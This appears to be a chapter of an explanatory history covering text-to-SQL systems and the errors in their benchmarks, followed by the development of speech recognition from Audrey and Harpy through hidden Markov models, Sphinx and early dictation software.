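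Database researchers had meanwhile made some progress by indexing a database's own contents. *Natural Language Data Interfaces* (Koutrika, 2024) describes systems from after 2000 that did this. Given the keywords "movie Brad Pitt", such a system could match "movie" to a table and the name to a row in Person, then look for a short chain of tables connecting them. These systems needed little preparation for a new database, but Affolter and colleagues found that keywords were enough only for simple questions. "All movies with rating higher than the rating of 'Sin City'" contains a second query inside the first, and a system has to analyse the sentence's structure to find it.

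### Neural translation and unseen databases

Work on learned systems grew rapidly after 2017, when researchers began training neural networks to translate questions into SQL as if it were a foreign language. The input is the question and the names of the tables and columns. An encoder turns these into lists of numbers and adjusts the numbers for each item according to the others, which helps the network connect "actor" in the question with the Actor table. A decoder then predicts the most probable query. Koutrika credits two large datasets, WikiSQL and Spider, with prompting much of this work.

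WikiSQL provided many examples, but *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes the dataset's questions as limited to single tables and a small part of SQL. The Brad Pitt question would not fit because it uses four tables.

*Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) removed both limits. Eleven college students annotated its 10,181 questions on 200 databases covering 138 subjects. The training and test sets used different databases, so a network trained on films might have to answer questions about hospitals using only the names of unfamiliar tables and columns. The best model got 12.4% of the queries right.

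The programs hadn't become worse. Most earlier tests had used a single database and repeated the same queries in training and testing, so they didn't measure whether a program would work on a new database.

### Putting the database's structure in the prompt

The training text of large language models includes a great deal of SQL, so a special training set became optional. Software can put a description of the tables in the prompt, followed by the question. In 2023 the database company Snowflake tested Meta's Code Llama on Spider with a few examples in the prompt and no further training, and the model answered 70% of the questions correctly. Snowflake quotes 76% for GPT-4 in a similar test.

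These figures aren't strictly comparable with the 12.4% of 2018. Yu and colleagues compared each query with a reference query, whereas Snowflake ran both and compared the results, so a different but equivalent query could count as correct. Networks trained specifically for the task had also improved by then, partly because they started from pre-trained language models such as BERT. Accuracy therefore didn't rise in a single jump when chat systems arrived, but prompting did abruptly reduce the preparation needed.

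ClickHouse's *توليد SQL بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, from another database company's manual, includes a log that shows how little preparation was still needed. The user only had to connect to the database and supply an access key for Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. Nobody had written a grammar or any training pairs for this database. Asked "Can you tell me the most expensive place to buy a house in 2021?", Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed 37 databases, picked "uk", listed its nine tables and looked up the columns of the table of house prices. It then wrote a query that averaged the prices in each place, left out places with fewer than ten sales and sorted the rest.

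The model had also interpreted "most expensive" as the highest average price and treated nine sales as too few to count. Both choices are sensible, but the user had specified neither.

### BIRD and Spider 2.0

Researchers responded to rising scores on Spider with harder tests. The main one, BIRD, dates from 2023 and contains 12,751 question–query pairs on 95 databases, according to *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. Its data are large and untidy, as real data tend to be, and it supplies written hints about what terms mean in a particular database. These hints serve part of the purpose of LUNAR's dictionary. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, scored 36% with the hints and 25% without.

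XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, introduced in 2024, uses databases from real business applications, often with more than 1,000 columns. Some answers take over 100 lines of SQL. The highest score on Spider 2.0-Snow, a version with 547 questions, had reached 90.31% by the end of May 2026, achieved by usenative.ai's Native mini. *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a top leaderboard score of 82% on BIRD in August 2026.

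| Test | Early score | Later score | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 12.4% (2018) | 86.6% (GPT-4o) | Yu and colleagues; XLANG Lab |
| BIRD | 24% (T5-3B, February 2023) | 82% (August 2026) | BIRD; Zhu and colleagues |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | 24% (an agent using o1-preview) | 90% (May 2026) | XLANG Lab |

Joined end to end, these figures would show accuracy collapsing each time a new test came out. But GPT-4o, which scored 86.6% on Spider, solved only 10.1% of the original Spider 2.0 tasks. Several older systems also appear on the leaderboards of both BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow:

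| System | BIRD | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 66.7% | 1.3% |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 60.4% | 0% |
| DAIL-SQL | 57.4% | 2.2% |
| DIN-SQL | 55.9% | 0% |

DAIL-SQL and DIN-SQL even used a newer language model on the harder test, GPT-4o instead of GPT-4. Part of the fall in scores may have little to do with understanding English, because SQL differs between products and Spider 2.0-Snow requires Snowflake's version. In *Dial*, for example, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Agentar-Scale-SQL, a strong system on BIRD, write a query for an Oracle database. The query's logic was right, but it wouldn't run because it ended with "LIMIT 10", where Oracle uses "FETCH FIRST 10 ROWS ONLY".

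Progress looks much smoother within one test. On BIRD, GPT-4 had an error rate of 45% in July 2023, and a year later the best system had 28%, more than a third lower. Over the next two years the best error rate fell by about a fifth each year, to 18%. BIRD's first entries are a poor guide to the pace, because it lists T5, a 2019 model, and Codex, a 2021 model, within two weeks of each other in February 2023. On Spider 2.0-Snow, neighboring scores between 24% and 90% are never more than ten points apart, but the entries are undated, so they can't show how fast the field moved.

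It is odd that progress on BIRD slowed while language models were improving quickly. Mistakes in the answer key are one likely reason.

### Mistakes in the answer keys

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) checked the 498 distinct questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD. They found that 52.8% were ambiguous or had a wrong reference query or hint. One question is about enrolment in grades 1 through 12, but the reference query uses a column that also counts kindergarten. In Spider 2.0-Snow, they found faults in 76 of the 121 questions with public reference queries (62.8%). One query swaps latitude and longitude and so searches for weather in the wrong place. XLANG Lab updated the Spider 2.0-Snow reference queries in October 2025, after this audit, so the rate may now be lower.

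To measure the effect, Jin and Zhu took 100 BIRD questions, corrected the 48 that had faults and retested 16 systems. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%. The new ranking correlated only weakly with the old one. A difference of a few points on the leaderboard is therefore poor evidence that one system is better than another.

In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) traced more than two-thirds of apparent failures on Spider, BIRD and a third test to faulty answer keys. Even a correct key can be too narrow. In *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit*, Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026) point out that a request for "a list of customers" could reasonably return names, ID numbers or both, yet most scoring software allows only one reference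 query.

Scoring queries by their results can also make a system look too good. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, took queries that had returned the right result during training and used a checking program to compare their logic with that of the reference queries. On average, 32.8% were not equivalent. One query averaged the prices of individual items instead of whole orders, and it passed because the customer had only ordered one item at a time.

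Zhu and Choi also had experts check about 2,500 of BIRD's training examples, and 61% contained errors. They used the corrected examples to train Kimi K2.6, an openly available language model. With 16 attempts per question and a majority vote, it scored 93.0% on a version of Mini-Dev with corrected queries, and 94.2% when the questions and hints were corrected too. Data engineers and database students had scored 92.96% on BIRD, but on a different set of questions, so the comparison with people is approximate. Zhu and colleagues reported scores of around 85% for general-purpose models such as Claude Fable 5. On questions like BIRD's, then, the best system is about as accurate as a trained person, and the 82% on the public leaderboard is misleadingly low.

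The 90% on Spider 2.0-Snow is harder to interpret. XLANG Lab published the expected answers in December 2024 so that developers could score their own systems, but developers can also use them to tune a system to match the answer key, including its mistakes. In *Spider2 Under the Microscope*, Emergence AI examined 32 answers that did not match the key and attributed 28 of the mismatches to the benchmark. In 20 cases, the live data had changed since the benchmark's makers recorded the answer, so even a perfect system would lose those points.

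### What a new database still requires

Building a first usable interface once took a specialist weeks or more, and now it takes a few minutes. This is the most abrupt change in the history of typed database questions, though it barely shows in accuracy scores. Getting reliable answers still takes work, because table names alone don't show what a company means by its terms. For one BIRD question about sodium-free recipes, the hint defined "sodium-free" as containing no sodium, but the model Zhu and Choi were training counted anything below 5 as sodium-free. Emergence AI found 11 points open to interpretation in a single question about how long website visitors took to make a purchase, including the time zone and what counted as a visit.

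A company that wants dependable answers has to write such definitions down, and results on real data suggest that this matters. *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark* (Brown, 2026) tested models connected to ClickHouse's own data warehouse on 201 questions, and the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, got 76.6% right. On *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, 2026), which tests models in back-and-forth exchanges with a user, GPT-5 completed 8.67% of the tasks in one setting and 17% in another. Newer models may do much better, but this is another case of scores starting low again on a harder test.

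Failures have also become harder to notice. LADDER often rejected questions it couldn't handle, so the user knew something had gone wrong. A language model nearly always produces a query that runs, and users can't easily tell a wrong total from a right one. Alrashed and colleagues tried having a separate model check each query, for example by translating it back into English and comparing it with the original question. Their methods caught 64% of a leading system's errors, which would let the system decline to answer in those cases instead of returning a wrong number.

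## How speech recognition moved from one trained voice to any speaker

A typed question gives the computer the words themselves, but a spoken question arrives as sound, which varies with the speaker, the speed and the neighbouring words. In 1952 the Audrey system could identify ten words from one person. By the end of the 1980s, several research systems could recognise sentences drawn from a vocabulary of about a thousand words, spoken without pauses by new speakers. Over that period, most researchers replaced stored examples and hand-written rules with statistical methods. Historians and participants disagree about whether this change was a sudden advance.

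### Formants and stretched templates

Audrey recognized spoken digits by their vowels. The throat and mouth resonate at certain frequencies, called formants, which shift as the tongue and lips move. The "ee" in "three" therefore has different formants from the "oo" in "two". According to Furui's *50 Years of Progress in Speech and Speaker Recognition Research* (2005), Audrey's builders at Bell Laboratories measured the formants during the vowel of each digit. The machine then looked for the digit with the most similar pattern.

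This works badly for a speaker the machine was not trained on. A shorter vocal tract produces higher formants, so one person's vowel can resemble a different vowel spoken by someone else. Spicer writes that Audrey worked only for its inventor, and that IBM's Shoebox, which William Dersch built about ten years later, did much the same thing. *Machine Recognition of Human Language*, a 1960s survey, reports that the machines of the 1950s recognized very few words and that engineers had adjusted them for particular speakers. No machine could handle continuous speech, and according to the survey, one was unlikely to do so before 1970.

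The length of a word also varies. Suppose a recogniser stores "six" as four slices of sound (s, i, k, s). A user who drawls the word might produce seven (s, s, i, i, i, k, s). If the program compares the two lists slice by slice, only the first pair matches. A method called dynamic time warping lets one stored slice match several spoken ones. Both opening s's match the first stored s, all three i's match the stored i, and the k and final s match the last two stored slices.

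To find the best alignment, the program fills in a grid with a row for each stored slice and a column for each spoken one. In each square it writes the smallest total mismatch of any alignment up to that point, which it calculates from neighbouring squares. In this example it fills in 28 squares instead of listing every possible alignment. It repeats the process for each stored word, or template, and picks the word with the lowest total. Furui credits the method to Vintsyuk in the Soviet Union and, independently, to Sakoe and Chiba at the Japanese company NEC. Few people outside the Soviet Union knew of Vintsyuk's work until the 1980s.

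Stretching a template corrects for differences in speaking speed but not for differences between voices, so each new user had to record the whole vocabulary. In the 1970s, researchers at Bell Laboratories tried to avoid this by grouping similar recordings of a word to find out how many templates would cover everybody. This is practical for ten digits, but a thousand-word vocabulary requires recordings of every word from many people, and more recordings whenever the vocabulary grows.

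### Pierce's letter

John Pierce of Bell Laboratories thought most of this work was a waste of money. In a 1969 letter published in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, he wrote, "General-purpose speech recognition seems far away. Special-purpose speech recognition is severely limited" (quoted in 2021 slides from the engineering association IEEE).

Furui's Japanese-language *Whither Speech Recognition?* (古井, 2015) summarises Pierce's reasoning. On a noisy train, native speakers of English can follow a conversation that fluent foreigners can't, because much of what people think they hear is a guess based on what they know. A general recogniser would therefore need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Pierce added that the field had spent a great deal without producing any solid knowledge.

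The letter was also rude. Wilpon (1994), in *Applications of Voice-Processing Technology in Telecommunications*, quotes its reference to "mad inventors and unreliable engineers". Writing in 1969, Pierce compared the field's appeal to that of schemes for making petrol out of water, getting gold from seawater, curing cancer or flying to the moon, where astronauts landed that year.

Bell Laboratories stopped its research on speech recognition and resumed it only some years later, when Fumitada Itakura arrived from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Wilpon, who worked for Bell Laboratories' parent company AT&T, writes that Pierce's letter reduced research elsewhere but did not end it. Wilpon nevertheless thought that Pierce had been completely right about general recognition. In 1994 no machine could transcribe natural speech as well as a trained stenographer, for the reason Pierce had given.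 But Pierce wrongly assumed that a recogniser with a tiny vocabulary would be of little use.

### Harpy and the defence programme

Two years after the letter, the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), began a five-year programme with unusually exact goals. According to *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, by 1976 a system was to accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and misunderstand less than 10% of what they said. The planners allowed slight tuning for each speaker, a highly artificial grammar and a narrow subject. Even so, they gave the project only a "moderate chance of success".

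In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Raj Reddy compares several systems that his group at Carnegie Mellon University built in turn. Hearsay-I, demonstrated in June 1972, used knowledge of the subject to rule out bad guesses. When somebody dictated a chess move, for example, it could reject interpretations that made no sense on the current board. It got 7% of the words wrong in chess, but 45% over a wider range of tasks, where 69% of the sentences contained an error. Dragon followed in April 1974 and cut the share of sentences with errors to 51%, but it was five to ten times slower.

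Harpy, from September 1976, met the goals. Its users asked for documents from a collection, with questions such as "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" Before anyone spoke, the software worked out every sentence the grammar allowed and stored them all in one network. Erman and colleagues illustrate this with a toy grammar in which a sentence may be "please help" followed by "me" or "us", or "please show" followed by "me" or "us" and then "everything" or "something". All six possible sentences share the node for "please".

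The software next replaced each word with a small graph of its possible pronunciations, and applied rules for how sounds change where two words meet. For the full vocabulary of 1,011 words, the network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile. Each path from start to end was a permitted sentence in one of its permitted pronunciations. *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), Lowerre's thesis, explains that the program learned its sound templates, and partly its pronunciations, from recordings.

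When a user spoke, Harpy divided the sound into segments and worked through them from left to right. At each segment, it extended the routes it was following by one node and added a score for how well that node fitted the sound. It then dropped every route whose score fell too far behind the best one, a method called beam search. Harpy kept more routes when the sound was ambiguous, which made it slower than when the sound was clear. It typically had to examine only about 3% of the nodes, while Dragon had searched every path.

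Harpy got 3% of the words wrong and misunderstood 5% of the sentences. Reddy was proud that it fulfilled one of the few five-year predictions in artificial intelligence to come true on time and within budget. But Harpy's templates were speaker-dependent. In a smaller experiment on strings of digits, its word error rate was 2% with templates made for the speaker. With one set of templates for everybody, tested on 20 people of whom ten were new to the system, the rate was 7%. Over the telephone it rose to as much as 11%.

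Magerman's 1994 Stanford thesis, *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition*, dismissed the whole programme. Magerman wrote that Harpy met the stated requirements of its contract by brute force but violated their spirit, because the approach would fail with a larger vocabulary or a wider subject. In Magerman's view, it left the field "no closer to automatic speech recognition than before the project began".

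Some of this criticism is fair. Erman and colleagues also worried that the network would become very large for a more complex language, and Reddy conceded that Harpy would not easily extend beyond 10,000 words, though his group was already working on a version that kept the network on disk. Nobody could list in advance every sentence that a person might dictate in a letter. But Magerman, who did the thesis research with IBM's rival speech group, was too harsh, because beam search didn't depend on the artificial grammar. It remained the most widely used search method for decades, according to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, a retrospective that Reddy wrote with Xuedong Huang and James Baker.

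### Choosing the most probable words

Erman and colleagues note that IBM's researchers, by contrast, wanted to rely much less on a narrow task and a strict grammar. Without a list of permitted sentences, a recogniser needs some other way to rank sensible word sequences above nonsense. In the 1970s, Fred Jelinek's team at IBM solved this by treating recognition as a calculation of probabilities.

Let X be the sound and W a possible sequence of words. The recogniser should choose the W that is most probable given X. By Bayes' rule:

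P(W|X) = P(X|W) × P(W) ÷ P(X)

P(X), the probability of the sound itself, is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect which one wins. That leaves:

chosen words = the W that maximises P(X|W) × P(W)

The two factors come from separate models. The acoustic model supplies P(X|W), the probability that somebody saying these words would produce this sound. The language model supplies P(W), the probability that somebody would say these words. Because the models are separate, the language model can learn from ordinary text, which is much easier to collect than recordings. The usual language model, the n-gram model, estimates the probability of each word from the one or two before it.

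Suppose that someone asks a phone to "wake me at ten" and runs the last two words together. The recogniser has two candidates, with these invented probabilities:

| Candidate | Acoustic model | Language model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| wake me at ten | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| wake me a tent | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The sound fits "a tent" four times better than "at ten", but people are 3,000 times more likely to say "wake me at ten" than "wake me a tent", so the correct sentence is 750 times more likely overall. If these are the only two possibilities, the probability that it is right is about 99.9%.

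The language model partly answers Pierce. A listener on a noisy train uses expectations to fill in what the ear misses, and P(W) is a crude numerical version of those expectations. It estimates only how often words occur together, without any understanding of alarms or tents. Furui describes an earlier use of a similar idea, in a recogniser that Fry and Denes built at University College in England in 1959. It recognised four vowels and nine consonants, and it became more accurate when they added statistics about which sounds may follow one another in English.

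### Hidden Markov models

The acoustic model still has to calculate P(X|W) for speech of any length and speed, so researchers used hidden Markov models. *Statistical Modelling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)* (Young, 2013) describes the standard design. English has about 45 basic sounds, or phones, and each has a small model with three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. A word is a chain of these models, and a sentence is a chain of words.

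Every ten milliseconds, the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next one, with fixed probabilities. Each state also has a probability distribution over the sounds it may produce. The states are called hidden because the recogniser can measure only the sounds.

A very small case shows the arithmetic. Take the word "at", give each of its two phones a single state, and suppose that the recording lasts only three slices. The first slice must belong to "a" and the last to "t". At each step the chance of staying is 0.5 and the chance of moving on is 0.5. Here are invented probabilities that each state would produce the slice actually recorded:

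| State | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| t | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Two paths are possible, depending on whether the middle slice belongs to "a" or to "t":

- a, a, t: 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.6) × (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.084
- a, t, t: 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.3) × (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.042

The total, 0.126, is the probability of the sound given the word. To save work, recognisers commonly use only the probability of the best path, here 0.084. A real sentence has hundreds of slices and far too many paths to list, so the software uses the Viterbi algorithm, which keeps only the most probable path to each state at each slice. This is the same method as the grid used for stretching templates, with probabilities in place of mismatches. At the end, the software traces the best path backwards to recover the words.

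Training uses the same kind of calculation. The developers have recordings and transcripts, but nobody has marked where each phone begins. The training program starts with a rough model and calculates how probable each state is at each slice. In the example, the middle slice belongs to "a" with probability 0.084 ÷ 0.126, or two-thirds, and to "t" with probability one-third. The program then recalculates what "a" sounds like, giving that slice a weight of two-thirds, and does the same for "t" with a weight of one-third. The new model fits the recordings at least as well as the old one, and the program repeats the process until the gains are negligible.

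No phonetician has to write down how an "a" differs from a "t". Magerman considered this the decisive change, because adapting a recogniser to a new subject or speaker now meant collecting recordings and retraining it instead of rewriting rules. Many experts were sceptical at first. According to Reddy's retrospective, linguists already knew that no natural language was simple enough for a Markov process to generate, and artificial intelligence researchers doubted that anything so simple could represent grammar and meaning. But the model only has to be a useful approximation, according to the retrospective. If something earlier in the sequence matters, the designer can add states that record it.

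### Training on many voices

Hidden Markov models were not enough to make a recogniser work for new speakers. A model trained on one person is fitted to that person's vowels, much as Audrey's circuits had to suit one voice. The obvious remedy is to train it on many people.

Kai-Fu Lee, a student of Reddy's, did this on a large scale for Sphinx, which dates from 1987. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *CMU SPHINX Tests (Prior to May 1988)*, Lee used 40 sentences from each of 105 speakers, or 4,200 in total. The recordings came from a collection that all the defence agency's contractors used. Because Sphinx built words out of phones, every speaker's "t" could help it recognise any word that contained one. Bell Laboratories' template method would have needed many people to record each word separately.

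Pooling voices makes each model less precise, however, because the model for a vowel must cover every speaker's version of it. Developers could recover some precision by accounting for the variation that neighbouring sounds cause. In Young's example, dictionaries give "mood" and "cool" the same vowel, but the surrounding consonants make it sound quite different. Similarly, the "p" in "stop that" loses its usual burst of air. Recognisers therefore use a separate model, called a triphone, for each sound in each combination of left and right neighbours.

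With 45 phones, there are 45³, or 91,125, possible triphones, and many would appear rarely or never in 4,200 sentences. Sphinx merged triphones that sounded alike so they could share examples. *An overview of the SPHINX speech recognition system* calls the merged units generalized triphones. Sphinx also had special phone models for function words, such as "the" and "of", which people tend to slur.

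The last problem is the shape of the distributions. Suppose that the main resonance of a vowel clusters around 500 hertz in one group of speakers and around 600 in another. A single bell curve centred on 550 would give the highest probability to a value that few people produce. A mixture adds several bell curves together, each with its own weight:

P(x) = 0.5 × (curve centred on 500) + 0.5 × (curve centred on 600)

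Large systems of the kind Young describes have 10 to 32 such curves for each state. Sphinx originally got a similar effect more simply. It matched each slice of sound to the nearest entry in a codebook of typical sounds and counted how often each entry occurred in each state. These counts can form two peaks as easily as one. Later recognisers also adjust to the user. They may rescale the frequencies to allow for the length of the speaker's vocal tract, or shift all the bell curves based on a little of the user's speech, so even a speaker-independent system can improve with a sample of someone's voice.

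### Sphinx's results and its claim to be first

Lee's thesis tested Sphinx on 150 sentences from 15 speakers. The sentences were database requests from a task called Resource Management, which had a vocabulary of 997 words. *The SPHINX speech recognition system* (Lee, Hon and colleagues, 1989) reports that an improved version got 96% of the words right with a grammar and 82% without one. The grammar had a perplexity of 60, so the recogniser was in effect choosing among 60 equally likely words at each point. Without the grammar, it chose among all 997 and made four and a half times as many mistakes.

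*Acoustic Modeling for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (1989), from Bell Laboratories, reports that several systems, including Sphinx, could recognise 90% to 95% of the words from unfamiliar speakers on a task of this size and difficulty. They used much the same methods, including hidden Markov models and phones modelled in context. Furui lists recognisers from BBN, SRI, MIT, Lincoln Laboratory and Bell Laboratories in the same government programme.

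Spicer calls Sphinx the first speaker-independent system for continuous speech, but speaker-independent recognition itself is older. In 1959 Forgie and Forgie at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built a machine that recognised ten vowels from any speaker, as long as each came between a "b" and a "t". Bell Laboratories experimented with grouped templates in the 1970s. Reddy's retrospective is therefore wrong when it at one point calls Sphinx the first system to demonstrate speaker-independent recognition of any kind.

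Even Spicer's narrower claim is too broad. About ten years before Sphinx, Reddy reported a test of Harpy on connected digits, using shared templates, that included ten people the system had never heard. By 1990, companies were selling equipment that recognised continuous digits from any caller, according to *A Perspective on Speech Recognition* (1990), also from Bell Laboratories. Commercial equipment for vocabularies of several thousand words still needed training on the user's voice and a pause after each word.

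Later in the retrospective, Reddy and his co-authors credit Sphinx with introducing speaker-independent recognition of continuous speech with a large vocabulary. This version of the claim is defensible, because Sphinx was the first system to work without a trained speaker, pauses between words or a small vocabulary. Engineers had already removed each of these three restrictions separately, and some of them in pairs.

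### Early telephone services

Systems that could recognize any speaker were useful long before they could handle a thousand words. A telephone company can't ask every caller to record templates, but its service may need only a few words. In 1981 NTT introduced Anser, which let customers of Japanese banks check their accounts by telephone. It recognized 16 words (the ten digits and six commands), and callers had to pause between them. A caller gave a service number, a branch number, an account number and a secret number, and a synthetic voice read out the balance.

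Wilpon reports an accuracy of 96.5%. If that figure is for a single word and errors are independent, the system would recognize all ten digits of a spoken number correctly about 70% of the time (0.965¹⁰). Anser still succeeded, and by the early 1990s it was handling more than 360 million calls a year for over 600 banks, although only about a quarter of customers chose to speak. Much of the demand arose because rotary-dial telephones, which made up more than 80% of Japanese telephones in 1981, could not send the tones that other automatic services relied on.

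American companies started with even smaller vocabularies. A service that Bell-Northern Research introduced in 1989 asked people whether they would accept a collect call, and it had to recognise only "yes", "no" and a few synonyms. It handled about 95% of suitable calls. AT&T wanted callers to choose among four types of call or ask for an operator, which required five words or phrases. In its trials in the mid-1980s, about 20% of callers added something extra, such as "I want to make a collect call please". The recognisers of the time were designed on the assumption that callers would say only the listed words.

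In 1990 AT&T developed a solution called wordspotting, in which the program looks for a key word and ignores the speech around it. After trials in Dallas, Seattle and Jacksonville in 1991 and 1992, the company announced that it would introduce the service widely. Wilpon expected it to handle more than a billion calls a year by the end of 1993, and valued automating the operators' work at well over $100 million a year. Special-purpose recognition was severely limited, as Pierce had said, but a five-word system could still be worth a lot of money because so many calls required only those words.

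### How sudden the statistical turn was

Magerman describes the arrival of hidden Markov models as a revolution and a giant leap, and traces it to a seminar in October 1980 at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Spicer describes the history of the field as decades of slow, continuous progress. The results are easier to compare side by side:

| System | Vocabulary | Speech | Speakers | Word errors |
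|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, 1976 | 1,011 words | continuous | system trained on each | 3% |
| Harpy, digits | 10 words | continuous | any | 7% |
| Anser, 1981 | 16 words | isolated | any | 3.5% |
| Sphinx, 1989 | 997 words | continuous | any | 4% with a grammar, 18% without |

Sphinx's best score was slightly worse than Harpy's from 13 years earlier, but Sphinx had to recognize speakers it had not been trained on. That change in conditions is the progress, and it can't be converted into years ahead of a trend. The tests also used different grammars and recordings. Spicer dates the widely available shared datasets to a new round of government funding that began in 1984, so there is no earlier series of scores from which to extrapolate. Scores are hard to compare even within Sphinx. In 1990 Huang, Alleva and colleagues reported a significant improvement in *Improved Hidden Markov Modeling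 for Speaker-Independent Continuous Speech Recognition*, but their error rate was 4.3% because they used a different test set.

The dates are better evidence, and they suggest that the change of method improved results slowly. Dragon used a Markov model in 1974 and made about a quarter fewer sentence errors than Hearsay-I. Its successor, Harpy, kept Dragon's single network but dropped the transition probabilities, and it performed best in the whole programme, which suggests that the statistical method alone was not enough to produce a leap. Furui writes that only a few laboratories, mainly IBM, the Institute for Defense Analyses and the Bakers' company Dragon Systems, understood hidden Markov models well until the mid-1980s, when researchers published the methods widely. Nearly every speech laboratory in the world then adopted them.

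Sphinx combined Markov models with Harpy's style of search, and it needed recordings from more than a hundred people and a computer that could process them. Reddy's retrospective credits much of the success of statistical methods to data and computing power. According to the retrospective, the computing power that the same money could buy doubled every 12 to 18 months. At that rate, the money that paid for Dragon's computer in 1974 would have bought between 400 and 8,000 times as much computing power in 1987. Methods that learn from examples gain more from this growth than methods that rely on hand-written rules, so they would have looked less impressive in 1974.

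The new method made steady improvement possible, since developers could add recordings or refine one part of the model without starting again. In two papers at a 1995 scientific meeting, researchers argued that recognisers made only about ten times as many errors as people and that incremental work would close the gap. Levinson (1995) disagreed in his introduction to the papers, *Speech recognition technology*, arguing that machines were still far from human performance and that reaching it would take another revolution in thinking.

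## Dictation software and the slow removal of its restrictions

AT&T's telephone service had to recognise only five words or phrases, but someone who dictates letters may use tens of thousands of different words. In the 1980s no desktop computer could recognise that many words in continuous speech as fast as people talk. The first dictation systems therefore required users to pause between words, read aloud so that the system could learn their voices, and buy extra circuit boards. Companies removed these restrictions one at a time over about ten years.

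Pauses between words made recognition much easier. *Speech Recognition* (2013), a handbook chapter, explains that early systems used the pauses to find where each word began and ended. Without them, a recogniser has to allow for a new word starting at almost any moment, which multiplies the possibilities it must compare.

### Tangora

IBM's researchers had worked on continuous speech since 1972, but their dictation system for personal computers required speakers to pause between words. According to *Speech recognition by statistical methods*, which describes their mid-1980s system for office letters, the computer could keep up only if the vocabulary was limited to 5,000 words and speakers paused briefly between them. *Experiments with the Tangora 20,000 Word Speech Recognizer* (Averbuch, Bahl and colleagues, 1987) describes a larger version, so Spicer's date of about 1985 for Tangora fits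 the 5,000-word version better. The researchers named the system after Albert Tangora, who typed 147 words a minute for an hour.

The 5,000-word vocabulary covered 92.5% of the words in business documents, leaving out about one in 13, while a 20,000-word vocabulary left out only one in 42. A missing word could also cause more than one error. When the team tested the 5,000-word system on sentences written for the 20,000-word system, 6.2% of the words were outside its vocabulary. The researchers expected a total error rate of about 9% but got 10.2%, most likely because each wrong guess led to errors in the words next to it.

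The larger system got 5.4% of words wrong on its own test, though the speakers were seven members of IBM's speech group reading prepared sentences. It needed an IBM PC AT, four signal-processing units and a second case to hold them. Even then it only just kept up with the speaker, taking 0.94 seconds to process each second of speech.

### Predicting the next word

Tangora relied heavily on a trigram model, the kind of n-gram language model that predicts each word from the previous two. Suppose that its training text consists of just four sentences:

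- please send the report
- please send the invoice
- please read the report
- please read the letter

To find the probability of "report" after "send the", the program divides two counts:

P(report | send the) = count("send the report") ÷ count("send the") = 1/2

"Invoice" also gets 1/2, but "letter" gets zero because "send the letter" never occurs in the text. Multiplying the acoustic model's score by zero gives zero, so the recogniser could never print "please send the letter", however clearly the user said it.

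More text helps, but it can't solve the problem. A 20,000-word vocabulary allows eight trillion three-word sequences. A collection of 40 million words, about what Dragon Systems used for a radiology model in 1990, could contain at most one in 200,000 of them. Developers therefore smooth the counts, which means moving some probability from sequences the program has seen to those it hasn't. One way is to mix the trigram estimate with estimates based on less context. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the example becomes:

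| Next word | Share after "send the" | Share after "the" | Share of all words | Smoothed probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| report | 1/2 | 2/4 | 2/16 | 46.3% |
| invoice | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 38.1% |
| letter | 0/2 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 8.1% |

The other four words in the text share the remaining 7.5%. "Send the letter" is now unlikely but possible, and a clear recording can outweigh its low probability.

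IEEE's *Speech Recognition* slides show how much two words of context help. A program that picked words only by their frequency in Shakespeare produced "It the what Hamlet handkerchief then aught enemies bones come madness". With two words of context, it produced "Rashly and praised be rashness for it", which is still nonsense but sounds like a sentence.

For dictation, the main benefit was help in choosing between words that sound the same. Tangora correctly transcribed "Twenty two people are too many to speak to", although "two", "too" and "to" can't be told apart by sound alone. Later words also helped identify earlier ones, so the program usually waited for two more words before making a final choice, a delay of about two seconds. Some versions displayed the provisional words faintly in the meantime.

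### Learning a voice and a vocabulary

New Tangora users read 100 sentences aloud, which took about 20 minutes. The script had only 700 different words, but this was enough to train the system for its full 20,000-word vocabulary, because different words share the same sounds.

DragonDictate, made by the company James and Janet Baker founded in 1982, Dragon Systems, eliminated the reading session. The program came with models of 16,000 common words and phrases, adjusted them during use, and added others up to a total of 30,000 (Baker, 1989, *Dragondictate (TM)-30k*). After each word, it listed its guesses and typed the top one unless the user told it to keep looking (Deseret News, *U.S. Company Introduces First Speech Typewriter*). Each accepted word gave the program another recording paired with the correct text.

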